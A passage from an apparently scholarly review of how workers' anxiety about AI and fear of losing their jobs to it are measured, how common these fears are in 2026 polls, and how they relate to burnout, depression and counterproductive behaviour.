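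Among the 400 workers, AI use anxiety and job insecurity correlated at 0.54, so they shared about 29% of their variation. AI use anxiety correlated at −0.38 with personal utility, but job insecurity did not correlate with it, so workers who feared for their jobs were no less likely to find AI useful. When Kim and Park merged the two dimensions in the sample of 300, the CFI fell from 0.935 to 0.878, which is good evidence for measuring them separately.

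The separation isn't perfect, though. AI use anxiety did not form its own factor in the sample of 235. In the sample of 400, one of the four job insecurity items was tied slightly more closely to AI use anxiety than to job insecurity. That item was about AI replacing people in general, while the other three were about the worker's own skills, career or job.

Park and colleagues report that the American scale can predict "important recruiting outcomes". Kim and Park tested this with the 300 workers, all of whom had at least some interest in changing jobs. Half read about a company where AI interviewed and assessed applicants, and half read about one where people did. Kim and Park expected workers with more AI use anxiety or job insecurity to be less attracted to the company that used AI.

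In the AI group, neither dimension correlated significantly with attraction to the company or willingness to accept a job there. In the group that read about human interviewers, both had small positive correlations with these outcomes (0.21 to 0.27), so anxious workers may have been drawn to human interviewers more than they were put off by AI. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The scenarios may not have been distinct enough, since workers who read about human interviewers still rated the company's use of AI at about 4 out of 7, against 5 in the AI group, possibly because they had just answered 27 questions about AI.

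Neither outcome is a strain, so even a successful test would not have shown whether these dimensions predict exhaustion or poor mental health.

Other attitude scales are shorter or more general. Schepman and Rodway (2020), in *Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, measured attitudes to AI with two factors, positive and negative. Kim and Park found that the negative factor correlated at 0.57 with AI use anxiety. Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, tested nine items on 1,083 people in Germany, with three items each on work, healthcare and education. The nine items took about two minutes, short enough for a large social survey. But they are all favourable statements, so a low score may reflect boredom with AI rather than fear of it.

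### Which kinds of AI anxiety hold together?

*The AI Stress and Anxiety Scale (AISAS)* describes a scale that, unlike most of these, separates stress from anxiety. Its developers began with 62 items, asked experts to rate them, and surveyed representative samples of 301 and 324 adults in the United Kingdom. They found four factors: job-related concerns, AI-related stress, privacy concerns, and concerns about AI consciousness and threats to human existence.

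Worries about privacy were widespread in these samples, but stress from AI was infrequent. A questionnaire that combined the two would make AI look more stressful than people found it. The full scale has a reported alpha of 0.92, but its total score doesn't separate privacy worries from stress, which is the distinction that makes the scale useful. Both samples represented the general public, so the low level of stress may not apply to people who work with AI every day.

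In *The Social Anatomy of AI Anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) used items from existing scales to survey 1,151 adults on nine dimensions. Seven were fears or aversions: general AI anxiety, technoparanoia, technophobia, anxiety about interacting with AI, job-replacement anxiety, sociotechnical blindness, and fear that machines will revolt. The other two were confidence with technology and an inclination to learn about AI.

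The items in each dimension were internally consistent, with alphas of at least 0.80, and the nine dimensions were distinct from one another. Uğur and Dursun also set aside 30% of the sample to confirm the structure, which fitted well (CFI 0.943, RMSEA 0.045). Researchers can therefore measure fear of replacement separately from fear of AI in general.

Sociotechnical blindness and technoparanoia were the strongest predictors of general AI anxiety, and job-replacement anxiety was a fairly weak one. A company whose staff score high on a general AI anxiety scale therefore can't assume that they are worried about their jobs. All the dimensions in the analysis, together with demographic details, accounted for 51% of the variation in general AI anxiety. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the analysis used some fears about AI to predict another.

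### AI awareness and AI job insecurity

In 2018 Brougham and Haar published a measure of "STARA awareness", which is how far employees think smart technology, artificial intelligence, robotics and algorithms (STARA) will affect their career prospects. *Insights into the relationship between usability and willingness to use a robot* describes it as four items on whether such technologies could replace a person's job. *AI in medical education* used an adapted seven-item version for medical students.

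Many later papers refer to "AI awareness" instead. *How AI Awareness Impacts Employee Adaptive Performance* gives the usual definition, which is the extent to which employees think AI is replacing jobs and threatening their careers. The paper also notes that the concept derives from job insecurity. A typist who knows nothing about AI but expects it to replace them would therefore score higher than an engineer who builds AI systems and feels safe in their job.

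The term "awareness" has misled researchers too. *Psychological assessment of AI-based decision support systems* cites a finding that professionals with high awareness of AI and robotics tend to feel less secure in their jobs. It then argues that introducing an AI system probably makes users more aware of AI, which could make them feel less secure. This argument takes awareness to mean familiarity with AI. If awareness instead means expecting to be replaced, the finding is nearly circular, because expecting to be replaced is a form of job insecurity.

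Roll and colleagues make a similar criticism of the original measure, which Brougham and Haar adapted from a single job insecurity scale. One item is about worry over one's future in the organisation because technology is replacing employees, which is simply job insecurity. Brougham and Haar also showed that the measure was reliable, but not that it was valid, meaning that it measures what it should.

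Roll and colleagues developed the Occupation Insecurity Scale to measure a wider threat than losing one job. A waiter who loses a job can apply to another restaurant, but if restaurants in general automate, the waiter may need a new occupation. They ran focus groups in Britain and Belgium, including one with ten former miners whose occupation had already disappeared, and reviewed 34 existing insecurity scales. The scale has six items on the occupation disappearing and five on its tasks changing. They tested it on 1,373 British employees in December 2020, and the two parts had alphas of 0.94 and 0.83. The items are about technology in general, and the test took place almost two years before ChatGPT was released.

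Scales of job insecurity due to AI vary a lot in quality. *Profiles of job satisfaction among industrial workers* used a nine-item scale covering replacement, changes to the job and interaction at work. The scale fitted the data well (CFI 0.988), but the results imply that its three parts correlate above 0.7, so workers may not distinguish clearly between them. *The rise of AI in the workplace* took four items from an existing questionnaire and relabelled them "AI-related insecurity".

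*The impact of artificial intelligence application on employees' job insecurity* measured job insecurity with seven items, not all of which are about insecurity. One is about anxiety over losing one's job, but others are about the organisation making work more challenging or requiring stronger abilities. Someone who has just been promoted might agree with both of these. The researchers had changed the item on challenge from one about the employer providing stimulating work, which is normally a good thing.

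Ulusoy, İşcan and Boz (2026), in *Yapay Zekâ Kaynaklı İşsizlik Korkusu Ölçeği* ("AI-induced fear of unemployment scale"), surveyed 722 insurance company employees. None of the Turkish scale's 25 items is about losing a job. Ten are about the employer, such as whether it rewards good performance. Five are about anxiety over AI products, five about confidence and pride in one's work, and five about the benefits of technology and adapting to it.

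### One fear under four names

Techno-insecurity, AI awareness, job-replacement anxiety and AI job insecurity all include the fear that technology will take people's jobs. The table shows what else each score includes. The counts for techno-insecurity and job-replacement anxiety come from Roll and colleagues, and the last row describes the Korean AAAW.

| Name | Items on replacement | What else affects the score |
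|---|---|---|
| Techno-insecurity | One on new technology threatening job security, one on updating skills to avoid replacement | Three items on relations with co-workers, such as feeling threatened by those with better skills |
| AI awareness | Technology replacing employees and harming one's future | Robots, algorithms and other technology besides AI |
| Job-replacement anxiety | Two on AI taking jobs, one on AI replacing humans | Three items on dependence, lost reasoning skills and laziness |
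| AI job insecurity | Three on one's own skills, career or job | One item on people at work in general |

Assuming that the various AI anxiety scales measure the same thing because they share a name is an example of what psychologists call the jingle fallacy. The opposite mistake, the jangle fallacy, is to assume that two measures differ because their names do.

The first mistake can lead researchers to count the same fear twice, because some AI anxiety scales already include fear of replacement. *Corporate sustainability and artificial intelligence-enabled workforce transformation* proposes that AI anxiety makes employees feel less secure in their jobs. This is plausible, but a test that used one of those scales could count fear of replacement as part of both AI anxiety and job insecurity.

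Overlap can also make a stressor look weaker than it is. Suppose that AI awareness and AI job insecurity correlate at 0.80 with each other and that each correlates at 0.30 with exhaustion. If a researcher puts both into one analysis, the standardised coefficient for each is

β = (0.30 − 0.80 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.80²) ≈ 0.17

A second researcher who measures only AI awareness will report 0.30. The two studies' results would seem to conflict on how harmful AI awareness is, even if the workers in both were equally afraid and exhausted.

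Averages are just as hard to compare. In a pilot survey by Roll and colleagues, 167 people in Flanders averaged 1.77 out of 5 on the fear that their occupation would disappear but 2.83 on the expectation that it would change. Two studies that each used only one of these sets of items could therefore report very different levels of insecurity for the same people.

Giving all four measures and a general job insecurity scale to the same workers would be the best way to find out how much the measures overlap. Kim and Park made part of this comparison and found that general job insecurity correlated at 0.40 with the AI job insecurity dimension, so someone can feel insecure for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a failing employer. Until researchers make the full comparison, the wording of a scale's items is a better guide to what it measures than its name.

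### Choosing an instrument

None of these instruments is a diagnostic test. Researchers have not validated a cut-off score for any of them, which would require comparing scores with clinical assessments of the same people. Splitting a sample at its average into "high" and "low" anxiety shows only who scored above or below that average.

| Purpose | Instrument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare general fear of AI with earlier studies | Wang and Wang's 21-item scale, with a score for each factor | Only two of the six job replacement items are about AI taking jobs |
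| Separate unease about using AI from fear of replacement | AAAW, in the 25-item version or the Korean one by Kim and Park | Its known tests concern recruitment, not strain |
| Separate stress from anxiety | AI Stress and Anxiety Scale | Tested on the general public rather than on workers |
| Measure fear for one's career in a few items | Brougham and Haar's STARA awareness | Barely distinguishable from job insecurity |
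| Measure fear that an occupation will disappear or change | Occupation Insecurity Scale by Roll and colleagues | Covers technology in general and predates generative AI |
| Study researchers' worries about accuracy and rules | The 20-item scale by Alshaibani and colleagues | Marginal fit in a sample made up mostly of students |
| Add a brief measure to a large survey | The three work items by Gnambs and colleagues | Measures how favourable people are to AI, not how anxious they are |

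## How many workers are worried, and about what?

In American polls from 2026, the share of people who expected AI to take jobs ranged from 6% to 71%, depending largely on the question. These polls use single questions rather than validated scales, so they show how common a worry is but not how strong.

Gallup, an American polling company, asks workers whether they worry about various things "happening to you, personally, in the near future". Since 2017 the list has included "that your job will become obsolete because of technology" (Gallup, 2023). The share who worried about this stayed between 13% and 17% until 2021 and then reached 22% in 2023, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reported that it had since risen to 27%, up seven points in a year.

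The latest figure comes from telephone interviews with 507 workers in August 2026. Gallup (2026) reports a margin of error of four points for its full sample of 1,200 adults, which implies about six points for the workers alone. The margin for a change between two polls of this size is roughly eight or nine points, so chance alone could explain the seven-point rise since 2025, but could not plausibly explain the doubling since 2017.

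In the same poll, 33% of workers feared a cut in benefits and 24% feared a layoff, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

### How the question changes the answer

The table lists six questions that pollsters asked Americans in 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) and Ipsos, for Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), polled adults in general. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), which an advocacy group funded, covered people who had or wanted work. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reported on a much larger Gallup survey of employees.

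| What people were asked about | Who answered | Share who agreed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years | 3,488 adults, June | 71% | Pew Research Center |
| AI in workplaces will make the worker experience worse, by eliminating jobs and adding pressure | 1,533 people in the workforce, June | 67% | Ipsos |
| Worry that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work | Adults, June | 53% | Reuters |
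| Worry that technology will make their own job obsolete in the near future | 507 workers, August | 27% | Saad |
| New technology, automation, robots or AI is very or somewhat likely to eliminate their current job within five years | 23,717 employees, February | 18% | Kemp |
| "AI will replace my job" | 1,309 employed people, June | 6% | Ipsos |

The 67% and the 6% come from the same survey, so a difference between samples cannot explain the gap, but the answer options explain some of it. When asked about workplaces in general, people had to choose between two statements, and the more pessimistic one combined job losses with pressure to be more productive. Someone who worried only about the pressure would probably have chosen it too. When asked about their own job, workers had five options, and 24% said that AI wouldn't replace them but would make their work harder or less satisfying, four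 times as many as expected to lose their job.

Workers can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still expect to keep their own without contradicting themselves. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the nine in ten who expected to keep theirs. People may also be too optimistic about their own prospects, but these polls can't show whether they are.

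Gallup's 18% is higher than Ipsos's 6% partly because it includes people who answered "somewhat likely". Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that in most Gallup surveys since 2023, only about 3% to 4% of workers thought they were very likely to lose their job. Gallup's question also covers robots and other automation.

Gallup's August question measures the affective side of job insecurity (worry), while its February question measures the cognitive side (perceived likelihood).

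The share of workers who say they are worried is also higher when surveys ask about duties instead of whole jobs. Newswise reported that 38% of the 2,515 workers surveyed by the American Psychological Association in April 2023 worried that AI might make some or all of their duties obsolete. Gallup's figure for the whole job was 22% that August. A headline that "four in ten workers fear AI" could therefore greatly overstate how many are worried about their whole job.

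Repeated questions avoid most of these problems because the wording stays the same. Pew's figure rose from 64% in 2024 to 71%, and Gallup's rose from 15% in 2025 to 18%, according to Fortune (2026). Worry has grown on three different questions, which is better evidence of a real increase than a rise on any one of them.

### Falling behind, monitoring and loss of skill

In a survey by the testing company ETS and The Harris Poll, 58% of workers feared becoming obsolete because they lacked the skills they needed, the highest figure for fear of falling behind (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *Workers Are Worried Their Skills Won't Keep Up*, 2026). ETS sells skills tests, so it has an interest in the result. Skills can also go out of date for reasons other than AI.

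Jobs for the Future (JFF), an American non-profit, asked workers a narrower question: "How prepared do you feel to use AI effectively in your job?" In JFF's *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026), 36% felt somewhat or very prepared in November 2025, down from 45% in 2024. The share who gave the neutral answer rose from 35% to 40%, and the share who felt unprepared rose from 21% to 24%. The unprepared share includes those who felt "not prepared at all", who rose from 10% to 17%. JFF deliberately included extra people without a four-year degree, women, people of color and people with criminal records, so its percentages may not match those for American workers as a whole.

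Workers who feel unprepared for AI are not necessarily frightened by it. More than half of the workers in the JFF survey (52%) saw no need to develop new skills because of AI. In an earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*, 52% of workers felt worried about how employers might use AI in future, 36% felt hopeful and 33% felt overwhelmed. Some evidently felt more than one of these.

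The best official figures on monitoring are European, but they measure disapproval rather than fear. *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), a summary of a survey for the European Union, reports that 63% of Europeans took a negative view of using digital technology to monitor workers, and 78% took a negative view of using it to fire them automatically. Yet 67% approved of using the same kind of technology to improve workers' safety. *AI use at work* (Dell'Anna and Yilmaz, 2025) reports that 66% of EU employees thought AI and other recent digital technologies benefited their work, while 21% thought they harmed it. Many Europeans seem to welcome the technology but object to particular uses of it.

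For *OSH Pulse 2025* (2025), EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, commissioned interviews with more than 28,000 workers in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. EU-OSHA later told a summit on healthy workplaces that one in four had digital tools that allocated their tasks or shifts or otherwise directed their work.

*Over 9 in 10 Favor Pro-Worker AI Agenda*, from the union federation AFL-CIO, reports a US poll in which 7% of employed respondents said their employer had told them how or when AI was monitoring them, and 70% said it had not. The 70% must include people whose employers don't monitor them with AI. The poll also found that 94% of people think workers should know about such monitoring, but people can hold that view without feeling anxious.

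Evidence on loss of skill is weaker. Trade and Industry Development's *63% of Workers Say AI Will Make the Workplace Feel Less Human* (2026) describes a poll in which 57% of workers picked the erosion of human skills as one of the year's biggest workforce issues, ahead of job displacement at 49%. But when asked about their own biggest worry about AI, more workers chose job loss (29%) than loss of creativity or critical thinking (20%). Misuse of data and loss of privacy came second at 23%. The poll appears to be a company's marketing, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The reversal is still plausible, since a person can lose a job much faster than a skill.

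### Who worries most

Younger workers worry more than older ones. In Gallup's August poll, 34% of workers aged 18 to 44 feared that technology would make their job obsolete, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over, as Sputnik reported. The 15-point gap is too large to be only chance, even in a sample of 507. JFF found that 44% of those aged 16 to 34 had considered changing careers because of AI, compared with only 4% of workers aged 55 or over. This much wider gap is partly due to older workers having fewer years left in which to change careers.

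Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, also found that a third of Generation Z workers spoke positively about AI's effect on the workplace, compared with 47% of those born between 1965 and 1980, according to CBS News' *Younger workers are more scared of AI than older employees, survey finds*.

Some survey questions show little difference by age. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, worry was fairly even across age, gender and education. That question also covered other members of the household, so a 60-year-old who felt safe might have answered yes because of a daughter who had just started work. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs in the country rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, when it was about the same as among people aged 30 to 64.

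Workers in finance and insurance were especially worried. Nearly a third thought their job was likely to be eliminated within five years, according to Gallup figures reported by the management site People Managing People. Gallup also compared occupations using estimates of how many of their tasks generative AI can do. Workers in occupations with higher estimates were more likely to fear for their jobs, and the gap began to widen in early 2026.

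Low earners seem to worry more than high earners about losing their jobs to AI. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reported that 10% of workers earning under $50,000 in the Ipsos survey expected AI to replace their job, compared with 5% of high earners. The figure was 12% for Black workers and 4% for white workers. Low earners also used AI less, so their fear can't come mainly from watching a chatbot do their work. They may worry more because they have less saved or are less confident that their employer would find them another role, but the survey didn't test this.

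Gallup reported in September 2026 that workers who use AI frequently worry more about their jobs than those who use it occasionally. The study covered nearly 30,000 American workers in four rounds between 2023 and early 2026 (Dunham, 2026, *AI is fueling job fears. Strong managers can ease them*). In most rounds, people who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as those who used it a few times a month or year to think their job was very likely to disappear within five years. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points.

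The link between frequent use and fear was weaker among workers with supportive employers. It was 6.8 points smaller among those who strongly agreed that they were respected at work, and 11.1 points smaller among those who strongly agreed that their organisation cared about their wellbeing. Among infrequent users, the quality of management made little difference. The two reductions can't be subtracted from the 6.7-point gap, because that gap covers only people who answered "very likely". Makridis compares the 6.8 points with the roughly 19% who answered "somewhat" or "very likely".

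Gallup followed the same people over time, which rules out stable differences such as a generally anxious personality, but not changes that affect both AI use and fear. An employer in financial trouble might cut jobs and push its staff to use AI in the same year, and staff might feel less respected as a result. A worker who is already afraid might also start using AI every day to look indispensable. Makridis writes that AI use "raises anxiety about job displacement", which is a stronger claim than this design can support.

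### Is the worry reasonable?

In Gallup's data for the first quarter of 2026, only 1% of Americans unemployed after a layoff named AI or automation when asked to give, in their own words, the main reason they lost their jobs. Workers who used AI regularly were less likely to have been laid off, according to Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*. So the workers who most fear being replaced have lost their jobs less often so far, though their occupations or seniority may have protected them more than their use of AI did.

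The 1% is probably too low as an estimate of AI's part in layoffs, because employers don't always tell people why they were laid off. Gallup's employee survey suggests that AI may be contributing to job cuts in large organisations. Among those with at least 10,000 staff, 33% of employees at organisations that had adopted AI reported job cuts, compared with 23% at those that had not. But large adopters may differ in other ways. For example, more of them may be in technology, where companies were already cutting jobs.

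Employment and hiring records are more useful here than workers' beliefs about their own layoffs, but studies of these records have mixed results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure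 to AI, which suggests that a weak economy or some other cause contributed.

Young workers therefore have more reason to worry than older ones, at least in the United States and France. However, the French figures are about hiring, while most poll questions are about losing a job. A 24-year-old programmer with a permanent contract may be fairly safe in that job and still have trouble finding another.

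This evidence doesn't settle whether the 18% who expect to lose their jobs within five years are right. They answered in February 2026, so nobody can check until 2031, and AI is improving too quickly for the past three years to be a reliable guide. "Somewhat likely" is also too vague to score as right or wrong. If each of the 18% had an even chance of losing their job, AI and automation would eliminate 9% of current jobs in five years, even if everyone else kept theirs. Employment data don't yet show losses on that scale.

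Polls of employees also leave out people who never got hired. JFF partly addressed this gap by asking whether AI had affected people's ability to get a job. Overall, 26% said AI had made it harder and 28% said easier, but among workers with less than a year's experience, 39% said harder.

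## Does fear of losing a job to AI harm wellbeing?

Workers who fear losing their job to AI report worse wellbeing, on average, than workers who feel safe, and the link is moderate. Most studies of this fear surveyed people only once, so they can't show that the fear came before the poor wellbeing. Research on job insecurity, the fear of losing a job for any reason, is older and includes studies that followed thousands of people for years.

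### Ordinary job insecurity and health

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have linked job insecurity to poor health for more than twenty years. *No security* (2002) found that insecure workers had poorer health and viewed their jobs and employers less favorably. *Job insecurity and mental health* (Llosa et al., 2018) pooled 56 samples with 53,405 people and found that insecure workers reported more depression, anxiety and emotional exhaustion and were less satisfied with life, in both richer and poorer economies.

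Studies that follow people over time are more informative. *Mental illness rates among employees with fixed-term versus permanent employment contracts*, a Danish study, cites a meta-analysis by Rönnblad and colleagues of 14 such studies, with 43,568 participants. Workers who felt insecure in their jobs had 1.52 times the odds of poor mental health compared with secure workers, and all 14 studies found higher odds among insecure workers. If 10% of secure workers had poor mental health, about 14% of insecure workers would.

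Rönnblad and colleagues could not establish a similar link for objective signs of insecurity, such as the type of contract. Feeling insecure seems to have mattered more than the contract itself. This fits the transactional theory, in which the harm depends on how people appraise their situation, but people prone to poor mental health may also be quicker to feel insecure.

*Perceived job insecurity, unemployment and depressive symptoms* (Kim and von dem Knesebeck, 2015) compared the fear of losing a job with being out of work. Across 20 cohort studies, the odds ratio for depressive symptoms was 1.29 for job insecurity and 1.19 for unemployment. This difference doesn't show that the fear is worse than the loss, because only six of the studies were about insecurity, three of those found no significant link, and the plausible range for insecurity (1.06 to 1.57) contains the range for unemployment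 (1.11 to 1.28). Another review, *Is an insecure job better for health than having no job*, found that insecurity and unemployment each had a significant link with health in 16 of 24 analyses.

A large German study linked worrying about one's job to slightly worse mental health, and unemployment to a larger drop. *Short- and long-term health effects of job insecurity* (Mikucka, Arránz Becker and Wolf, 2025) used survey data on 12,624 people from 2002 to 2020 and compared each person with themselves at other times, so a permanently anxious personality cannot explain the results. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's mental health was 1.92 points lower (about 0.13 standard deviations, a small difference) when they worried about their job and 4.62 points lower when they were unemployed.

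But people were worried about losing their job in 39% of the observations and unemployed in only 5%. Averaged over the whole sample, the drop in mental health associated with worry was about 0.75 points (0.39 × 1.92), compared with 0.23 points for unemployment (0.05 × 4.62). If both effects are causal, worry about job loss did about three times as much short-term damage in total as unemployment.

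Mikucka and colleagues also found that health recovered as soon as the worry ended, but not completely. One period of worry left a lasting loss equal to about 20% of the initial drop in mental health, and four periods left a loss of 68%. This could matter for AI, since workers may start worrying again with each new model. However, the researchers measured worry and health at the same time, so some people may have started to worry about losing their job because their health was getting worse.

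Two smaller studies examined whether job insecurity or depressive symptoms came first. *Prepartum working conditions predict mental health symptoms 14 months postpartum* followed first-time parents. Insecurity during pregnancy predicted depressive symptoms 14 months after the birth, but not once the researchers adjusted for the symptoms parents already had. In *Reciprocal longitudinal associations between job insecurity and depressive symptoms*, a Swedish study, 965 women aged 35 or under answered surveys two years apart. Insecurity predicted later depressive symptoms (0.106), but depressive symptoms did not significantly predict later insecurity (0.063). The two coefficients are close, so each may still influence the other.

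### Why waiting can harm people who keep their jobs

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job gives people not only an income but also a structure for the day, social contacts, an identity and a part in a shared effort. People who expect to be dismissed are unsure of keeping any of these, even while they are still at work. Kim and von dem Knesebeck describe this as a prelude to unemployment in which the person keeps facing an uncertain future.

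Uncertainty also makes it hard to act. A payroll clerk who has lost her job can claim benefits, look for work and cut her spending, but one who thinks software might replace her in one year, or five, or never, doesn't know whether to retrain, move house or do nothing. Llosa and colleagues quote a classic 1984 definition of job insecurity as "perceived powerlessness to maintain desired continuity in a threatened job situation". *Living in Liquid Times* likewise describes job loss as an uncertain and unwanted event that people usually appraise as a threat. The worry can damage health directly, through the body's stress response, or indirectly, if people drink or smoke more to cope with it.

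Fear of losing a job to AI may last longer than fear of an ordinary layoff. A factory closure has a date, after which the uncertainty ends, but AI keeps improving. Liang and Wong (2026), in *Navigating the Digital Storm*, argue that this makes the insecurity chronic, because training in any one skill soon goes out of date. *“Remaining Vigilant” While “Enjoying Prosperity”* adds that AI could reduce the openings at other employers. In the transactional theory, this makes the secondary appraisal worse, because the worker sees fewer options.

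### What the AI studies found

Liang and Wong also carried out the largest meta-analysis of this fear so far, with 96 samples and 43,104 employees. They combined studies of techno-insecurity, AI awareness, fear of robots and several similar concepts because they considered all of them measures of how much people feel technology threatens their jobs. Their results therefore cover more than AI, and some of the scales include items on other matters, as described earlier.

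| Outcome | Samples | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate strain, such as job stress and pressure | 15 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Longer-term wellbeing, such as freedom from burnout, anxiety and depression | 31 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Favourable attitudes to the job | 16 | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| Withdrawal, such as leaving or doing the minimum | 16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Resistance, such as hiding knowledge or breaking rules | 14 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
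| Basic task performance | 21 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Proactive behaviour, such as learning and innovation | 28 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The corrected correlation estimates what researchers would find if their questionnaires had no random error. The usual formula divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two scales' reliabilities multiplied together:

corrected *r* = *r* / √(α₁ × α₂)

If both scales have a reliability of 0.80, an observed correlation of −0.27 becomes −0.34 after correction for measurement error, close to the figure for wellbeing. The figures for withdrawal don't fit this pattern, because correcting 0.18 to 0.34 would require both scales to have a reliability of only about 0.53, far below the usual standard. One of these two figures is probably wrong, so the link with withdrawal is less certain than it looks.

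The observed correlation means that fear of losing a job to AI and poor wellbeing share about 7% of their variation. Liang and Wong estimate that 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.57 and −0.09, so the fear goes with much worse wellbeing in some groups and only slightly worse wellbeing in others. "Longer-term" describes the kind of outcome, such as burnout, not the length of the studies, most of which were cross-sectional.

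Liang and Wong write that there is "no doubt" that this kind of insecurity can do more harm than any other work stress, but they did not compare it with any other. For a rough comparison, the odds ratio of 1.52 for ordinary job insecurity converts to a correlation of about 0.11, assuming equal numbers of secure and insecure workers. The AI figure is more than twice as large, but the difference in study design could easily explain that. When people report their fears and their wellbeing in the same questionnaire, a bad week can make both answers more negative.

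Individual studies of AI awareness mostly agree with the pooled result. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* (Fang, Han and Ma, 2026) reviewed 43 studies, 20 of which measured burnout or part of it. In Kong and colleagues' 2021 survey of 432 Chinese hotel employees, those with higher AI awareness reported more burnout. Wang and Zhou found the same among 434 university teachers in China in 2025. Among the teachers, how supported they felt by their university and how committed they were to it partly mediated the link. Both surveys were cross-sectional.

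Fear of being replaced by AI is different from exposure to it, and studies of exposure have had mixed results. Among 300 employees in Pakistan, exposure to AI and automation correlated at 0.54 with burnout and 0.58 with anxiety. Among 197 Australian workers, using generative AI was not significantly linked to burnout. A three-wave survey of 416 South Korean professionals found no direct link between AI adoption and burnout, only an indirect one through job stress. Introducing AI does not necessarily exhaust workers, and much may depend on whether they think it is meant to replace them.

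### From AI awareness to exhaustion, step by step

Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Association Between AI Awareness and Emotional Exhaustion*, tried to explain how believing that AI could replace one's job might lead to exhaustion. In August 2024, they surveyed 303 employees of private companies in China, with an average age of about 30. They proposed that this belief makes workers feel insecure about their jobs, so they work longer hours to protect their position or learn new skills. This takes time from their families, and the combined demands of work and home wear them out.

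The standardised coefficients for this chain were 0.655 from AI awareness to job insecurity, 0.436 from job insecurity to work interfering with family, and 0.381 from that interference to exhaustion. The indirect effect is the three multiplied together:

0.655 × 0.436 × 0.381 ≈ 0.109

An employee whose AI awareness is one standard deviation higher would therefore be 0.109 standard deviations more exhausted through this chain. The standard deviation of exhaustion was 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 5, so the difference is about a tenth of a point. Long chains tend to produce small effects even when each link is strong, because each link passes on only part of the effect.

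The model also included two shorter routes and a direct one, and the four add up to the total.

| Route from AI awareness to exhaustion | Calculation | Effect | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through job insecurity alone | 0.655 × 0.341 | 0.223 | 34.4% |
| Through work interfering with family alone | 0.413 × 0.381 | 0.157 | 24.2% |
| Through job insecurity and then family | 0.655 × 0.436 × 0.381 | 0.109 | 16.8% |
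| Direct | | 0.159 | 24.5% |
| **Total** | | **0.648** | **100%** |

If the model were right, an employer could use it to compare remedies. Job insecurity is part of two routes that together make up 51% of the total, and work interfering with family is part of two that make up 41%. Keeping work out of employees' evenings could then help nearly as much as removing the insecurity, and would be easier for an employer that can't honestly promise to keep all its staff.

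There are good reasons to doubt the size of these effects, though. The correlations among the four measures ranged from 0.65 to 0.73, whereas the average observed correlation with wellbeing in Liang and Wong's meta-analysis was −0.27. The survey's respondents may have been unusually affected, or may have tended to agree with any statement. If each link in the chain were 0.30, the indirect effect would be only 0.027, too small to notice.

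The link between AI awareness and job insecurity is also partly circular because their measures overlap, as explained earlier. Studies that measured people more than once give it some independent support. *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior* cites a three-wave study of 402 Korean employees as evidence that AI makes people feel less secure in their jobs.

The order of the later steps is harder to defend. Zheng and Zhang say their evidence supports the view that family interference influences exhaustion, although they cite earlier research in which each caused the other. A single survey can't settle this, and they accept elsewhere in the paper that their data can't verify causes. The same answers would fit equally well if exhaustion came first. An employee who is already exhausted may have no energy left for their children in the evening, blame work for that,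 and begin to doubt that they can compete with a machine.

### Depression, quitting and reduced effort

According to *How AI Awareness Impacts Employee Adaptive Performance*, Brougham and Haar's original study of AI awareness found that employees with higher awareness were more depressed, more cynical and more likely to want to quit. They were also less committed to their employer and less satisfied with their careers. *The Association between Artificial Intelligence Awareness and Employee Depression*, a survey of 321 people in China, tested whether awareness leads to depression by exhausting people. It describes a vicious circle in which people who see AI as a threat avoid it, fall further behind what their changed job requires, and become more exhausted as a result.

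These studies measure depression by questionnaire score. Psychiatrists have also begun to write about the fear of being replaced. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review of how psychiatry might understand and treat such fears, proposes a category called "occupational displacement and role-loss anxiety", which covers the fear of no longer being needed as well as the fear of losing an income. The category is not a recognised diagnosis, so a doctor would still assess a worker with this fear for an existing condition, such as depression or an anxiety disorder.

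Some workers who fear losing their jobs to AI reduce their effort or work against their employer. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assist me or replace me?*, surveyed 327 Chinese employees who worked with AI in sales, manufacturing, logistics and other industries. Awareness that AI might replace them was positively associated with counterproductive behaviour, meaning acts that harm the organisation or the people in it (coefficient 0.448). The link was partly explained by exhaustion and by the psychological contract, the unwritten understanding of what employer and employee owe each other. Workers may feel they owe less to an employer they think plans to replace them.

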